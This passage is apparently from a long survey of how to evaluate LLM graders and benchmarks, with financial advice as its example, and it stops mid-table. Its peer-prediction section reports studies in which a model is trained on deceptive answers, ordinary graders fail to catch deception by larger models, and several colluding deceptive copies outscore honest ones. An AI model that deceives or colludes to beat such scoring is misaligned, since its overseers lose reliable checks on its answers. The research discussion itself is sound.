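Most tests of graders make each human rater choose a single label, even when the rater thinks two would be reasonable. A workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, gives two reasons why an item may have no single correct label. The instruction may lack the context needed to tell what the speaker meant, or it may rely on a poorly defined concept, such as "suitable".

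In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose that raters mark every label they find reasonable. This can change which grader looks best, as the following example shows.

A bank wants a grader to screen its chatbot's advice and tests two on ten answers. The experts agree that four answers are suitable and two are unsuitable. For the other four, every expert finds both labels reasonable, but most pick "suitable" if they must choose. Grader A labels these four suitable, along with one of the two clearly unsuitable answers. Grader B labels all six clear answers correctly and the other four unsuitable.

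| What counts as right | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| The label most experts pick when they must choose one | 9/10 | 6/10 |
| Any label the experts find reasonable | 9/10 | 10/10 |
| Blocking an answer if at least half the experts could reasonably call it unsuitable, and otherwise releasing it | 5/10 | 10/10 |

The usual method selects grader A, which made the only real mistake. Grader B is also much better for a cautious bank that wants to block anything doubtful. Grader A is better, by 9 to 6, for a bank that prefers to release every answer that half the experts could call suitable. The bank can't determine which policy to follow from the experts' labels.

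Forced choices hide the information needed to see any of this. Let $s$ be the share of experts who accept only "suitable", $b$ the share who accept both labels, and $f$ the share of that second group who pick "suitable" when they must choose. Then

$$P(\text{picks "suitable"}) = s + fb$$

Suppose experts must label a piece of advice either "suitable" or "unsuitable", and 80% pick "suitable". It might be that 80% accept only "suitable" and 20% accept only "unsuitable", or that everyone accepts both labels and 80% lean towards "suitable". The share who accept "unsuitable" is 20% in the first case and 100% in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the choices alone cannot distinguish such cases, even if nobody makes a mistake, unless the form has an option for each combination of labels.

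Guerdan and colleagues also tested five language models as graders of toxicity in online comments, using existing labels from people who had to choose one option. The data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say", and did not show how many of the people who chose these would also have accepted "toxic", so they tried a range of assumptions. For each assumption, they selected the grader that agreed best with the majority label, and measured how often its decisions to keep or remove a comment matched those implied by the full range of human judgments.

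When the assumed hidden share was 20% or less, the usual method selected the best grader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 30%, Sonnet's decisions matched only 55% of the time, compared with 84% for Mistral Small. The paper's headline result is this 34% loss from choosing the wrong grader (the 29-point gap divided by 84%).

The loss therefore depends on an assumption about which labels people would accept, and nobody asked them. In support of the 30% figure, Guerdan and colleagues point out that the two graders closest to the human ratings had hidden shares of 32% and 44%. But the other three had shares of 4% to 11%, and the graders are language models, whose judgments are weak evidence of what people would accept. The example above shows that the problem can occur, but we won't know its size in financial advice until someone asks advisers to mark every label they consider reasonable.

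Fixing the form need not require more ratings per item. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item worked as well as three for choosing a grader, as long as the form covered every combination of labels. For the bank, fixing the form would mean adding a third option, "either label is reasonable".

### When the reference answer is in the minority

Choosing one expert's answer as the reference can reverse a model's score. In *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) test models on 18 problems from mathematical modelling contests, in which teams choose their own assumptions and defend a recommendation. They first used one prize-winning paper per problem as the reference, then collected the other available ones and scored each model by its average closeness to all of them.

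One problem was whether momentum is real in tennis. Ten of the eleven prize-winning papers concluded that it was, but the eleventh, which was the reference, concluded that it was not. Scored against all eleven papers, a model that agrees with the majority gets 10/11 and one that agrees with the reference gets 1/11. If the reference alone had been used, the second model would have scored higher. Wu and colleagues say that the score reflects which valid statistical test a model chose rather than how good its modelling is, and they leave such problems out of their main ranking.

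Using a panel reveals the disagreement, but averaging over the panel still treats the majority as mostly right. Even if the lone paper had used the better test, a model that agreed with it would score 0.091. At least half of the problems also have panels of four papers or fewer, so one extra paper can change a score a lot.

Averaging experts' scores can also reward answers that no expert gave. Suppose half of a panel would sell all the shares and half would sell none. If the score falls from 1 to 0 in proportion to the distance from each expert's answer, selling half averages 0.5, the same as selling all or none. Selling half may be a reasonable compromise, but a halfway answer makes no sense for a choice such as whether to accept a pension transfer.

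Wu and colleagues also give zero to any answer that is physically impossible. In a problem about a dragon dance, this kind of check exposed an error in the reference, and the models were right. An evaluator of financial advice could similarly reject any plan that spends more money than the customer has or breaks a contribution limit, whatever the panel recommends.

### Expert checklists

An evaluator can have an expert write a checklist, as Saturn did, instead of storing a recommendation. Saturn failed any answer that missed a point, but *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) weights each point so that an answer can earn partial credit.

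The benchmark has 600 tasks in finance and 500 in law. The 182 contributors were lawyers, or finance professionals with a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. They based the questions on their own work or on what clients ask them. Each task has a checklist of 10 to 30 points, and the checklists contain 19,356 points in total. Each point has a weight from −10 to 10, with negative weights penalising faults such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code.

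The score is the total weight of the points that apply to the answer, divided by the total of the positive weights. Here is a made-up checklist for the retired customer's question:

| Point | Weight | Applies to the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| States that $1.1 billion of debt is due next year | 9 | yes |
| Explains that the company might cut its dividend to repay the debt | 7 | yes |
| Asks what other income the customer has | 6 | no |
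| Mentions tax on selling the shares | 2 | yes |
| Describes the dividend as guaranteed | −9 | no |

This answer scores 18/24, or 0.75. If it also described the dividend as guaranteed, it would score 9/24, or 0.375.

The main advantage of this method is that the adviser who would keep the shares and the adviser who would sell half could both accept the checklist, since none of its points requires either choice. But a checklist can easily turn back into a single reference answer. If its author added "recommends selling half the shares" with a weight of 10, an otherwise perfect answer that recommended keeping them could score at most 24/34, or 0.71.

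Akyürek and colleagues had an independent expert review the checklists, and report 93.9% agreement that the points were valid. This shows that the points rarely look wrong to another professional, but not that the second expert would have written the same points or given them the same weights, which is a much harder test. Two advisers might each approve of the other's checklist and still rank two models differently when using their own.

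Experts also have to decide whether each point applies. On 101 tasks, two experts gave the same verdict 79.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.589, according to Scale Labs, which publishes the benchmark's results. The automatic grader, OpenAI's o4-mini, agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with each other, at 80.2% with an average kappa of 0.603. Although the points were supposed to be objective, the two experts still disagreed on about one verdict in five, or roughly three on a typical checklist.

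In the original 2025 results, GPT-5 Pro had the highest scores on the harder half of the tasks, with 39% in finance and 37% in law. The best scores over all the tasks were 51% and 50%. Muse Spark 1.3 leads the latest Scale Labs leaderboard with 59.5% in finance and 61.6% in law, higher than the best 2025 results on either set of tasks. Checklists also give points for optional detail, so a score of 60% does not mean that 40% of the advice is wrong.

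Akyürek and colleagues found that models were better at following instructions than at showing how they reached a conclusion. Web search did not reliably help in their tests, although it greatly reduced unsupported claims in the tests by Fan and colleagues. On the harder finance tasks, it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 0.266 to 0.207 and GPT-5's from 0.394 to 0.382. Akyürek and colleagues attribute this to models relying too much on outside sources at the expense of a coherent answer.

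### Peer prediction

All these methods need experts. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) proposes one that needs neither experts nor reference answers. It adapts peer prediction, a technique economists developed to elicit honest reports when nobody can check them. Several models answer the same question, and each scores well if its answer helps predict the others' answers.

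A separate language model does the predicting. It first estimates how likely another model's answer $A_t$ is, given only the question. It then makes the same estimate after reading the answer being scored, $A_s$. The score adds up the improvements over all the answers $t$ and, if there are several predictors, over each predictor $j$:

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{t}\sum_{j}\big[\log P_j(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P_j(A_t)\big]$$

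For example, suppose the predictor gives a second model's answer a probability of 0.2, then raises it to 0.5 after reading the first model's answer. The first model scores $\log(0.5/0.2)$, or about 0.92. If a misleading answer from the first model had lowered the probability to 0.1, its score would have been about −0.69. Long answers have tiny probabilities, but the score depends only on the ratio.

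The idea is that informed answers reflect the world, which also shaped the other answers. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but those others can't predict the right solution.

A theorem shows that if all the models and predictors share the same beliefs about how the answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that a model that expects everyone else to be honest can't raise its expected score by lying. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. A second theorem shows that this remains approximately true when beliefs differ, if there are enough models and predictors and they all come from the same population.

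In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Retraining on the verdicts of an ordinary grader with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

Ordinary graders did worse than chance at spotting deception by models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction worked even when the size gap was more than 100-fold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak predictor relies heavily on what it reads because it can't work out the answer alone, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more than a stronger predictor's.

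A strong predictor can make scores worse for the same reason. When Qiu and colleagues compared scores with correctness, the correlation was 0.19 for a predictor with 0.5 billion parameters but −0.16 for one with 7 billion. An ordinary grader with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. The models in that comparison had at most 8 billion parameters, so the larger predictor had little or no disadvantage in size.

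All these experiments used questions with known answers, which the researchers withheld for checking. The correlation between a subject's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' prior beliefs differ more outside science. If so, the method is weakest on the kind of question experts disagree about.

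The guarantee also applies only when a single model is deceptive. In a test with four copies of one model and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, a single deceptive copy scored badly, but when two or three copies were deceptive, their answers scored higher than the honest ones. With a 360-million-parameter predictor, honest answers still scored higher when two copies were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

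Models can make the same mistake without colluding. Honesty here means reporting what a model believes, and models trained on similar text may share a false belief. If most of them tell a customer with several debts to pay off the one with the highest interest rate first and ignore the rent, their answers will predict one another well. A better-informed answer that warns about eviction should in theory still help to predict the others, but a weak predictor may treat it as an outlier.

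### What professional standards can lend to a benchmark

Professions judged advice with unknown outcomes long before language models existed. The suitability rule of FINRA, which oversees US brokers, requires a recommendation to have a reasonable basis and fit the client. English courts have traditionally judged a doctor's treatment by whether a responsible body of doctors would have accepted it. Both standards allow more than one acceptable choice, and a bad outcome alone does not prove the choice was wrong. The English test resembles marking every reasonable label, because a treatment can pass even if most doctors would have chosen another.

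A benchmark could use both parts of the suitability rule. To test for a reasonable basis, an evaluator can check the facts and assumptions behind the recommendation, much as for a forecast. To test for fit, the evaluator can ask the same question on behalf of two customers who differ in one important respect. For example, one might live on dividends while the other has a salary and thirty years until retirement. If the model gives both the same advice with the same warnings, it probably didn't account for their circumstances. The evaluator can detect this without knowing the best advice for either customer.

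The PRBench checklists already cover some of this, with separate finance categories for showing the working and for disclosing risks and regulations. About 30% of the tasks are conversations, but experts wrote the customer's messages and other models supplied the earlier replies, so the benchmark can't measure whether the tested model would have asked the right questions from the start. A human adviser usually asks these questions before recommending anything.

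A suitability standard can't rank two suitable recommendations, so it is better at identifying unacceptable advice than at choosing between good models. Experts also still have to decide what counts as reasonable, and those who graded PRBench answers often disagreed about much narrower points.

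## Should a model gain credit for saying it does not know?

A good adviser who does not know the answer says so. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks give a model no reason to do the same. These benchmarks award 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a wrong answer scores the same as an abstention. If a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ on average and abstaining scores 0. Guessing is therefore better even when the chance of being right is one in 365, as it is for a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

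Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, so a method that makes a model more honest about its ignorance can appear to make the model worse if the benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave none. The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but under its instructions an abstention may score lower than an answer rated fair despite factual errors.

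A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows the effect on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. Ranking by accuracy alone puts o4-mini first. When the prompt told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%, so it had ranked lower because it abstained more often, not because it had less knowledge.

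This explains what the tests reward, but not how much hallucination that reward has caused in current models. Kalai and colleagues also trace some errors to the first stage of training, in which a model only learns to predict text. They expect a model at that stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear exactly once. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that models can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining when they are uncertain.

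### The threshold rule

The remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. The evaluator picks a confidence threshold $t$ and states the scoring in the prompt: a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. Answering then beats abstaining only if its expected score is above zero:

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \iff p(1-t) > (1-p)t \iff p > t$$

For a model with a 60% chance of being right, the rule works out as follows.

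| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | abstain |

The 2025 paper gives the penalty at a threshold of $t = 0.75$ as 2, but the formula gives 3, which the 2026 version uses. An evaluator can get the same decisions without negative scores by awarding 1 for a correct answer, $t$ for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. When $t$ is 0.75, a guess is worthwhile only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

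Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some national school exams use them. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the penalty, and that the main benchmarks should adopt this approach instead of leaving it to specialised hallucination tests. The right penalty depends on the user and the possible harm, so developers would never agree on one figure. If the prompt states the penalty, a model can guess freely in a quiz and avoid guessing when someone asks about their pension.

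Kalai and colleagues tested a simple precaution against hallucination on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the precaution lowered all four models' scores, with Gemini's falling from 0.71 to 0.61. With a stated penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it raised all four, with Gemini's rising from 0.46 to 0.55. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero without the precaution, so each would have done better by abstaining from every question.

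### AA-Omniscience

One widely reported benchmark already penalises wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on business, law, health and three other fields, which models answer from memory. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident. With $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct and $i$ incorrect answers, and $a$ abstentions, the index is

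$$\text{OI} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, so this is the threshold rule with $t = 0.5$. At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that abstained from every question would have come fourth. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

Scores have risen a lot since. In the latest results, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable has the highest accuracy, 68%, but with an index of 46 it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Carbon's index and its published hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% correctly and about 5% wrongly. The table shows how Fable and Carbon would compare under other penalties if their answers stayed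 the same.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 59 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 |

Fable ranks first if the threshold is below about 0.35, and Carbon ranks first if it is higher. The comparison puts Fable at a slight disadvantage, because it might have abstained more often if it had been told that a mistake would lose three points.

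The benchmark's hallucination rate is also easy to misread, because it divides wrong answers by all the questions the model did not get right, including those it declined. Fable's rate is about 69%, although only about a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong.

### Do models follow a stated scoring rule?

A model might abstain more under a stated rule just because the prompt mentions abstaining. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the rule from the effect of the mention. The main experiment used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each saved at three stages of training, which gave 12 checkpoints. Each checkpoint received the same 500 trivia questions with the threshold set at 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. In half of the runs, the prompt also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the percentage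 of questions on which the models abstained, including two larger models that Moon tested separately.

| Model | No extra line: 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | Extra line: 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80 | 70 | 68 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5 | 6 | 5 | 95 | 94 | 94 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8 | 4 | 3 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 12 | 10 | 8 | 92 | 93 | 94 |
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | 24 | 20 | 19 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
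| Qwen3 14B | 19 | 17 | 19 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66 | 67 | 66 | 79 | 80 | 80 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made the penalty for a mistake nine times as large, yet average abstention fell by 0.8 points with the line and 5.5 points without it. Abstention had little room to rise from 93%, but it changed just as little in models that started much lower.

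Individual decisions were inconsistent too. A model that declines a question at one threshold should also decline it at any higher one, unless its confidence has changed. Without the extra line, one checkpoint broke this pattern on 40% of the questions.

These models may simply not have known how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon showed them a candidate answer, told them its probability of being correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. Some of them partly relied on their own opinion of the answer instead of the stated probability, which makes the test less clean. Qwen3 14B did better, at 0.46, but the table shows that this ability hardly affected its decisions about its own answers.

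All of these models are small, and the four much stronger ones that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, so the results from the small models are weak evidence about the best current models. But they do show that an evaluator needs to vary the threshold to find out whether a model adjusts to the stakes, because a high abstention rate alone doesn't establish it.

### Training the model or filtering its answers

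If a prompt is not enough, a developer can train the model to abstain or leave the decision to a separate component. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches with Qwen3 14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They trained the model using reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the threshold rule, and tried four variants with three training runs each.

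For the second, the original model always proposed an answer, and a selector estimated the chance that the answer was right. The system showed the answer only if this estimate exceeded the threshold. The selector was a copy of the model trained further on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. Terven and colleagues also calibrated it on separate questions, adjusting its estimates so that answers rated 80% likely to be right would be right about 80% of the time. Another filter, which needed less computation, used the original model's own confidence, calibrated in the same way.

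The table averages results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which was used in the reinforcement learning. The score is the one from the threshold rule, multiplied by $1-t$. The system was trained on questions from TriviaQA, but not on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Of those, wrong | Score | NQ-Open: answered | Of those, wrong | Score |
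|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best variant trained to abstain | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Model's own calibrated confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | n/a | 0 | 0% | n/a | 0 |

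On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter that uses less compute, and made fewer mistakes. Almost all the extra answers came at the 0.85 threshold, where the filter released only two answers out of 2,000. At 0.65, both answered about 40% of the questions, but 16.2% of the selector's answers were wrong, compared with 23.0% of the filter's. The reinforcement learning results varied too much between runs to show whether any variant helped. Reinforcement learning also used a different amount of training, so these results don't show whether the method works in general.

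On NQ-Open, nothing beat always abstaining, partly because the grading required an exact match with a stored answer. A person reviewed 150 responses and found that 40 marked wrong were right. Correcting those brought the selector's score to −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether the true score is positive or negative. Moon found a similar weakness in a filter calibrated on TriviaQA, which did worse than constant abstention at 0.75 on questions about more obscure subjects. A bank would need to calibrate such a filter on its own customers' questions, with answers that someone has checked.

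### What does silence cost the customer?

The obvious objection to penalties is that they make a model too cautious to be useful. The threshold rule treats an abstention as harmless, but a customer who asks on the last day of the tax year whether they can still use an allowance may lose it if the model declines to answer, just as they would if it wrongly told them no.

An evaluator could put this cost into the formula. If an abstention costs $k$ and a wrong answer costs $L$, answering is better when

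$$p - (1-p)L > -k \iff p > \frac{L-k}{1+L}$$

If a correct answer gains 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3 ($L = 3$), the model should answer when its confidence is above 75% if silence is harmless ($k = 0$), but above 50% if silence loses 1 point ($k = 1$). Benchmark designers rarely know $k$, though, because it depends on whether the customer can easily ask someone else.

A more practical response is to publish two numbers, which Terven and colleagues call coverage (the share of questions answered) and selective risk (the share of those answers that are wrong). Publishing both makes it clear when a model avoids errors by declining to answer. On SimpleQA, o4-mini had a coverage of 97% and a selective risk of 79%, while GPT-5-mini had 37% and 57%. GPT-5-mini made far fewer mistakes overall, but most of its answers were still wrong.

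An error rate can be misleading on its own. In the earlier results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. This means it declined or only partly answered 99% of the questions it did not get right. That honesty is admirable, but few people would choose the model as an adviser.

Coverage does not show which questions a model declined. A model that answers 90% of questions could decline every question about pensions, so evaluators should report both numbers by topic. They also need to check, as K-FinHallu does, whether each abstention was justified.

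### When the claim is contested

The threshold rule relies on the chance of being right, but it is unclear what that chance means when a claim is contested. Suppose again that 60% of qualified advisers would keep the retired customer's shares in the indebted company. If the benchmark stores the answer of one adviser chosen at random, "keep" has a 60% chance of matching it. If it stores the majority view of 500 advisers, the chance is nearly 100%. Neither figure is the chance that keeping the shares will turn out well, which might be what the customer cares about.

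If a single adviser's answer is the reference, a model that follows the rule answers "keep the shares" at a threshold of 0.5 and "I do not know" at 0.75. Neither response reveals the disagreement or any of the information the model has about it, including the debt and the reasons on each side.

An answer that explains how a question is disputed makes a claim about the world, which a grader can check against what qualified people have written, while "I do not know" describes the state of the model. Most scoring schemes have no category for an account of a dispute. The graders in *AA-Omniscience* choose between correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. They would probably mark such an account as partially correct or not attempted, both of which earn 0, the same as a blank. A request for more information also counts as not attempted, although asking about the customer's other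 income may be the best first reply. Kalai and colleagues call their three categories deliberately simple, and their 2025 paper mentions hedging, leaving out details and asking questions as other ways to signal uncertainty.

A hypothetical scoring scheme could separate ignorance from dispute. Before the test, qualified people mark each question as settled or contested. For a contested question, they list the credible positions and the main reasons for each. Settled questions follow the threshold rule, except that calling one disputed counts as a wrong answer. On a contested question, an answer that reports the dispute earns $d$, the share of the listed positions and reasons that it gives correctly. An abstention earns 0, and presenting one side as settled loses $t/(1-t)$.

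The table compares this scheme with one that has a single abstention category, at a threshold of 0.75. The single-category scheme uses "keep" as its reference answer for the first question.

| Question | Answer | One abstention category | Separate category for disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should I keep the shares? | Keep them | 1 | −3 |
| | I do not know | 0 | 0 |
| | Advisers disagree (no details) | 0 | 0 |
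| | Advisers disagree, with both positions and the reasons | 0 | 1 |
| | I would keep them, but other advisers would sell half, with the reasons | 1 | 1 |
| How much debt is due next year? | $1.1 billion | 1 | 1 |
| | Sources disagree about the amount | 0 | −3 |

The fifth answer matters because most customers want a recommendation. The scheme lets a model take a side, as long as it tells the customer that others would disagree. It gives no credit for a vague remark that opinions differ, and it penalises a model for inventing a controversy about a figure that the annual report states plainly.

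The threshold now has a clear meaning again, because whether qualified people disagree is itself a question with an answer. Let $q$ be the model's probability that the claim is contested. Reporting a dispute beats abstaining when

$$qd - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

If the model can describe the whole dispute ($d = 1$), this reduces to $q > t$. If it can describe only half of it, then at $t = 0.75$ it needs to be about 86% sure that a dispute exists. A flat answer is worth giving only if the chance that the question is settled and the answer is right exceeds $t$. That chance and the chance of a dispute can't add up to more than 1, so at any threshold of 0.5 or higher the model never has a reason both to describe a dispute and to give a flat answer.

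The test needs plenty of settled questions. At a threshold of 0.75, a model that could describe every dispute would gain points by calling everything disputed if more than three quarters of the questions were contested. A harder problem is deciding what counts as contested. If nine advisers in ten agree, the tenth may have noticed something important or may just be wrong, and the label determines whether a flat answer earns 1 point or loses 3. For such questions, it would be safer to publish the advisers' split and the model's answer without a score.

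## Does a good hallucination score show that a model is safe?

A bank that chooses the model with the lowest hallucination rate has not necessarily chosen one that protects customers' data, refuses to help with fraud and tells the truth under pressure. It can reasonably assume so only if different hallucination tests favour the same models, the scores reflect more than general ability, and models that make few false claims are also less willing to deceive.

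### Do the tests agree with each other?

Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from documents, has run a hallucination leaderboard since 2023. Each model summarises the same documents, and a detector the company trained checks whether each summary is consistent with its document. AA-Omniscience gives the model no document and penalises wrong answers from memory. The two could easily favour different models, because summarising well means leaving out whatever the document doesn't mention, while answering well from memory requires knowing the answer or admitting ignorance.

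In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on 121 models. Their hallucination tests include Vectara's summarization test and SimpleQA, which measures recall of facts from memory, as AA-Omniscience does. The table gives scores out of 100 for four of the models, where higher is better.

| Model | SimpleQA | Vectara's test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 96.0 |
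| Qwen3.5 122B | 44.9 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4o | 36.9 | 97.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 8.0 | 98.1 |

Gemma had the lowest SimpleQA score of the 20 models in the published hallucination table and the highest score for summaries. Across all 20, the rank correlation between the two tests is close to zero. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated. A bank that needs summaries of annual reports would learn almost nothing from the SimpleQA ranking about which model to choose.

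Even a single test can produce conflicting rankings, because knowing a lot and declining to guess are different abilities. In the latest AA-Omniscience results from Artificial Analysis, versions of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 take the top three places for accuracy, while Gemini 4 Argon (4%), Gemini 4 Carbon (11%) and Command A+ (14%) have the three lowest hallucination rates. Argon is not among the top three for net score, so it can have answered at most about half of the questions correctly. Noise is unlikely to explain the difference in rankings, because net scores on the public and private questions correlate at 0.991 across 86 models.

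The absolute rates also depend on the grader and the material. In December 2024, according to Bang and colleagues, Vectara's leaderboard gave hallucination rates of 1.5% for GPT-4o and 4.0% for Llama 3.3 70B. On Vectara's second leaderboard, a language model grades the answers after reading examples that people have labelled. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives the same two models rates of 15.85% and 16.44%. The order is unchanged, but GPT-4o's rate is more than ten times as high, and the gap between the models shrinks from 2.5 percentage points to about 0.6. Vectara has since replaced the data behind its original leaderboard with a larger and harder set.

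Bang and colleagues built three new tests for *HalluLens* and ran them on 13 models. The tests use short questions based on Wikipedia, prompts that call for long answers, and questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented bookshop in Hong Kong. GPT-4o had the highest precision on long answers but came tenth at recognising invented things. Llama 3.1 8B came tenth on long answers and second on invented things. Caution probably explains much of that second place, since the model also refused 83% of the short questions, all of which had answers on Wikipedia. These models are old, but the trade-off between caution and coverage applies to newer ones too.

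### Why TruthfulQA measures something else

Bang and colleagues define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text in its prompt. They therefore don't consider TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a hallucination benchmark, although many surveys list it as one. By their definition, a model whose training ended in September 2023 is out of date but not hallucinating if it says that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. If a document in the prompt says that the Games were in Cape Town and the model answers "Paris", the answer is true but is a hallucination.

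TruthfulQA mostly catches models repeating human falsehoods they learned in training. Bang and colleagues count this as a failure of factuality rather than hallucination, because such errors can be consistent with the training data. They also found outdated questions and wrong reference answers in the test, and they think it has leaked into training data. Someone who defines hallucination as any unsupported claim could reject their classification, but these other problems would still affect the test.

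In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) provide some evidence that TruthfulQA is different. They had a language model write new factual questions from Wikipedia pages, then compared how models ranked on these questions and on older tests. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation on the same scale, was 0.695 for SimpleQA and 0.653 for TriviaQA, but only 0.289 for TruthfulQA. Tests that ask for facts from memory therefore agree fairly well, so their disagreement with Vectara's test is more likely to be real.

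### Do the scores measure more than capability?

More capable models know more, so they should make fewer factual errors even if nobody has tried to make them safer. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, proposed a way to check how far a safety benchmark only measures capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each test to have the same mean and spread. They then calculated the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. If $B$ is the table of rescaled scores and $v$ is the list of weights, model $i$ has the capability score

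$$C_i = \sum_j B_{ij}\, v_j$$

This number captured 70.8% of the variation in the models' scores. The last step was to calculate the rank correlation between $C$ and each safety benchmark. The correlation was 0.62 for Chatbot Arena and 0.79 for MT-Bench, which its users treated as a measure of alignment with human preferences. The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so MT-Bench tracked capability about as closely as an ordinary capability test does. The paper uses the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

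The models are from 2024 or earlier, and neither MT-Bench nor Chatbot Arena tests hallucination, so these figures are only of historical interest. The method is still useful, but as the paper acknowledges, a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good. A test that assigned scores at random would have a correlation of about zero.

The hallucination score in *SSP-Bench* looks very much like a measure of knowledge. It counts both correct answers and refusals as successes, but the 24 models declined only 2.3% of the questions on average, so it is nearly the same as accuracy. In the main table of 14 models, the smallest, Gemma 3 1B, scored 46.4%, and the rest scored between 85.6% and 92.9%, which Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil call a knowledge plateau. That seven-point range depends on which models they put in the table. Gemma 3 4B, which appears only in the full set, scored 74.2%.

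The plateau may also come partly from how they chose the questions. They favoured questions on which older open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families disagreed, and such questions may be easy for all the strongest models. AA-Omniscience still shows large differences among leading models. A bank can therefore conclude only that this test barely separates good models, not that they all now hallucinate equally often.

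New tests also measured how well the same models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and protect personal information. The table shows the scores for the four sizes of Gemma 3 as percentages, where higher is better.

| Model | Avoids factual errors | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests | Protects personal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
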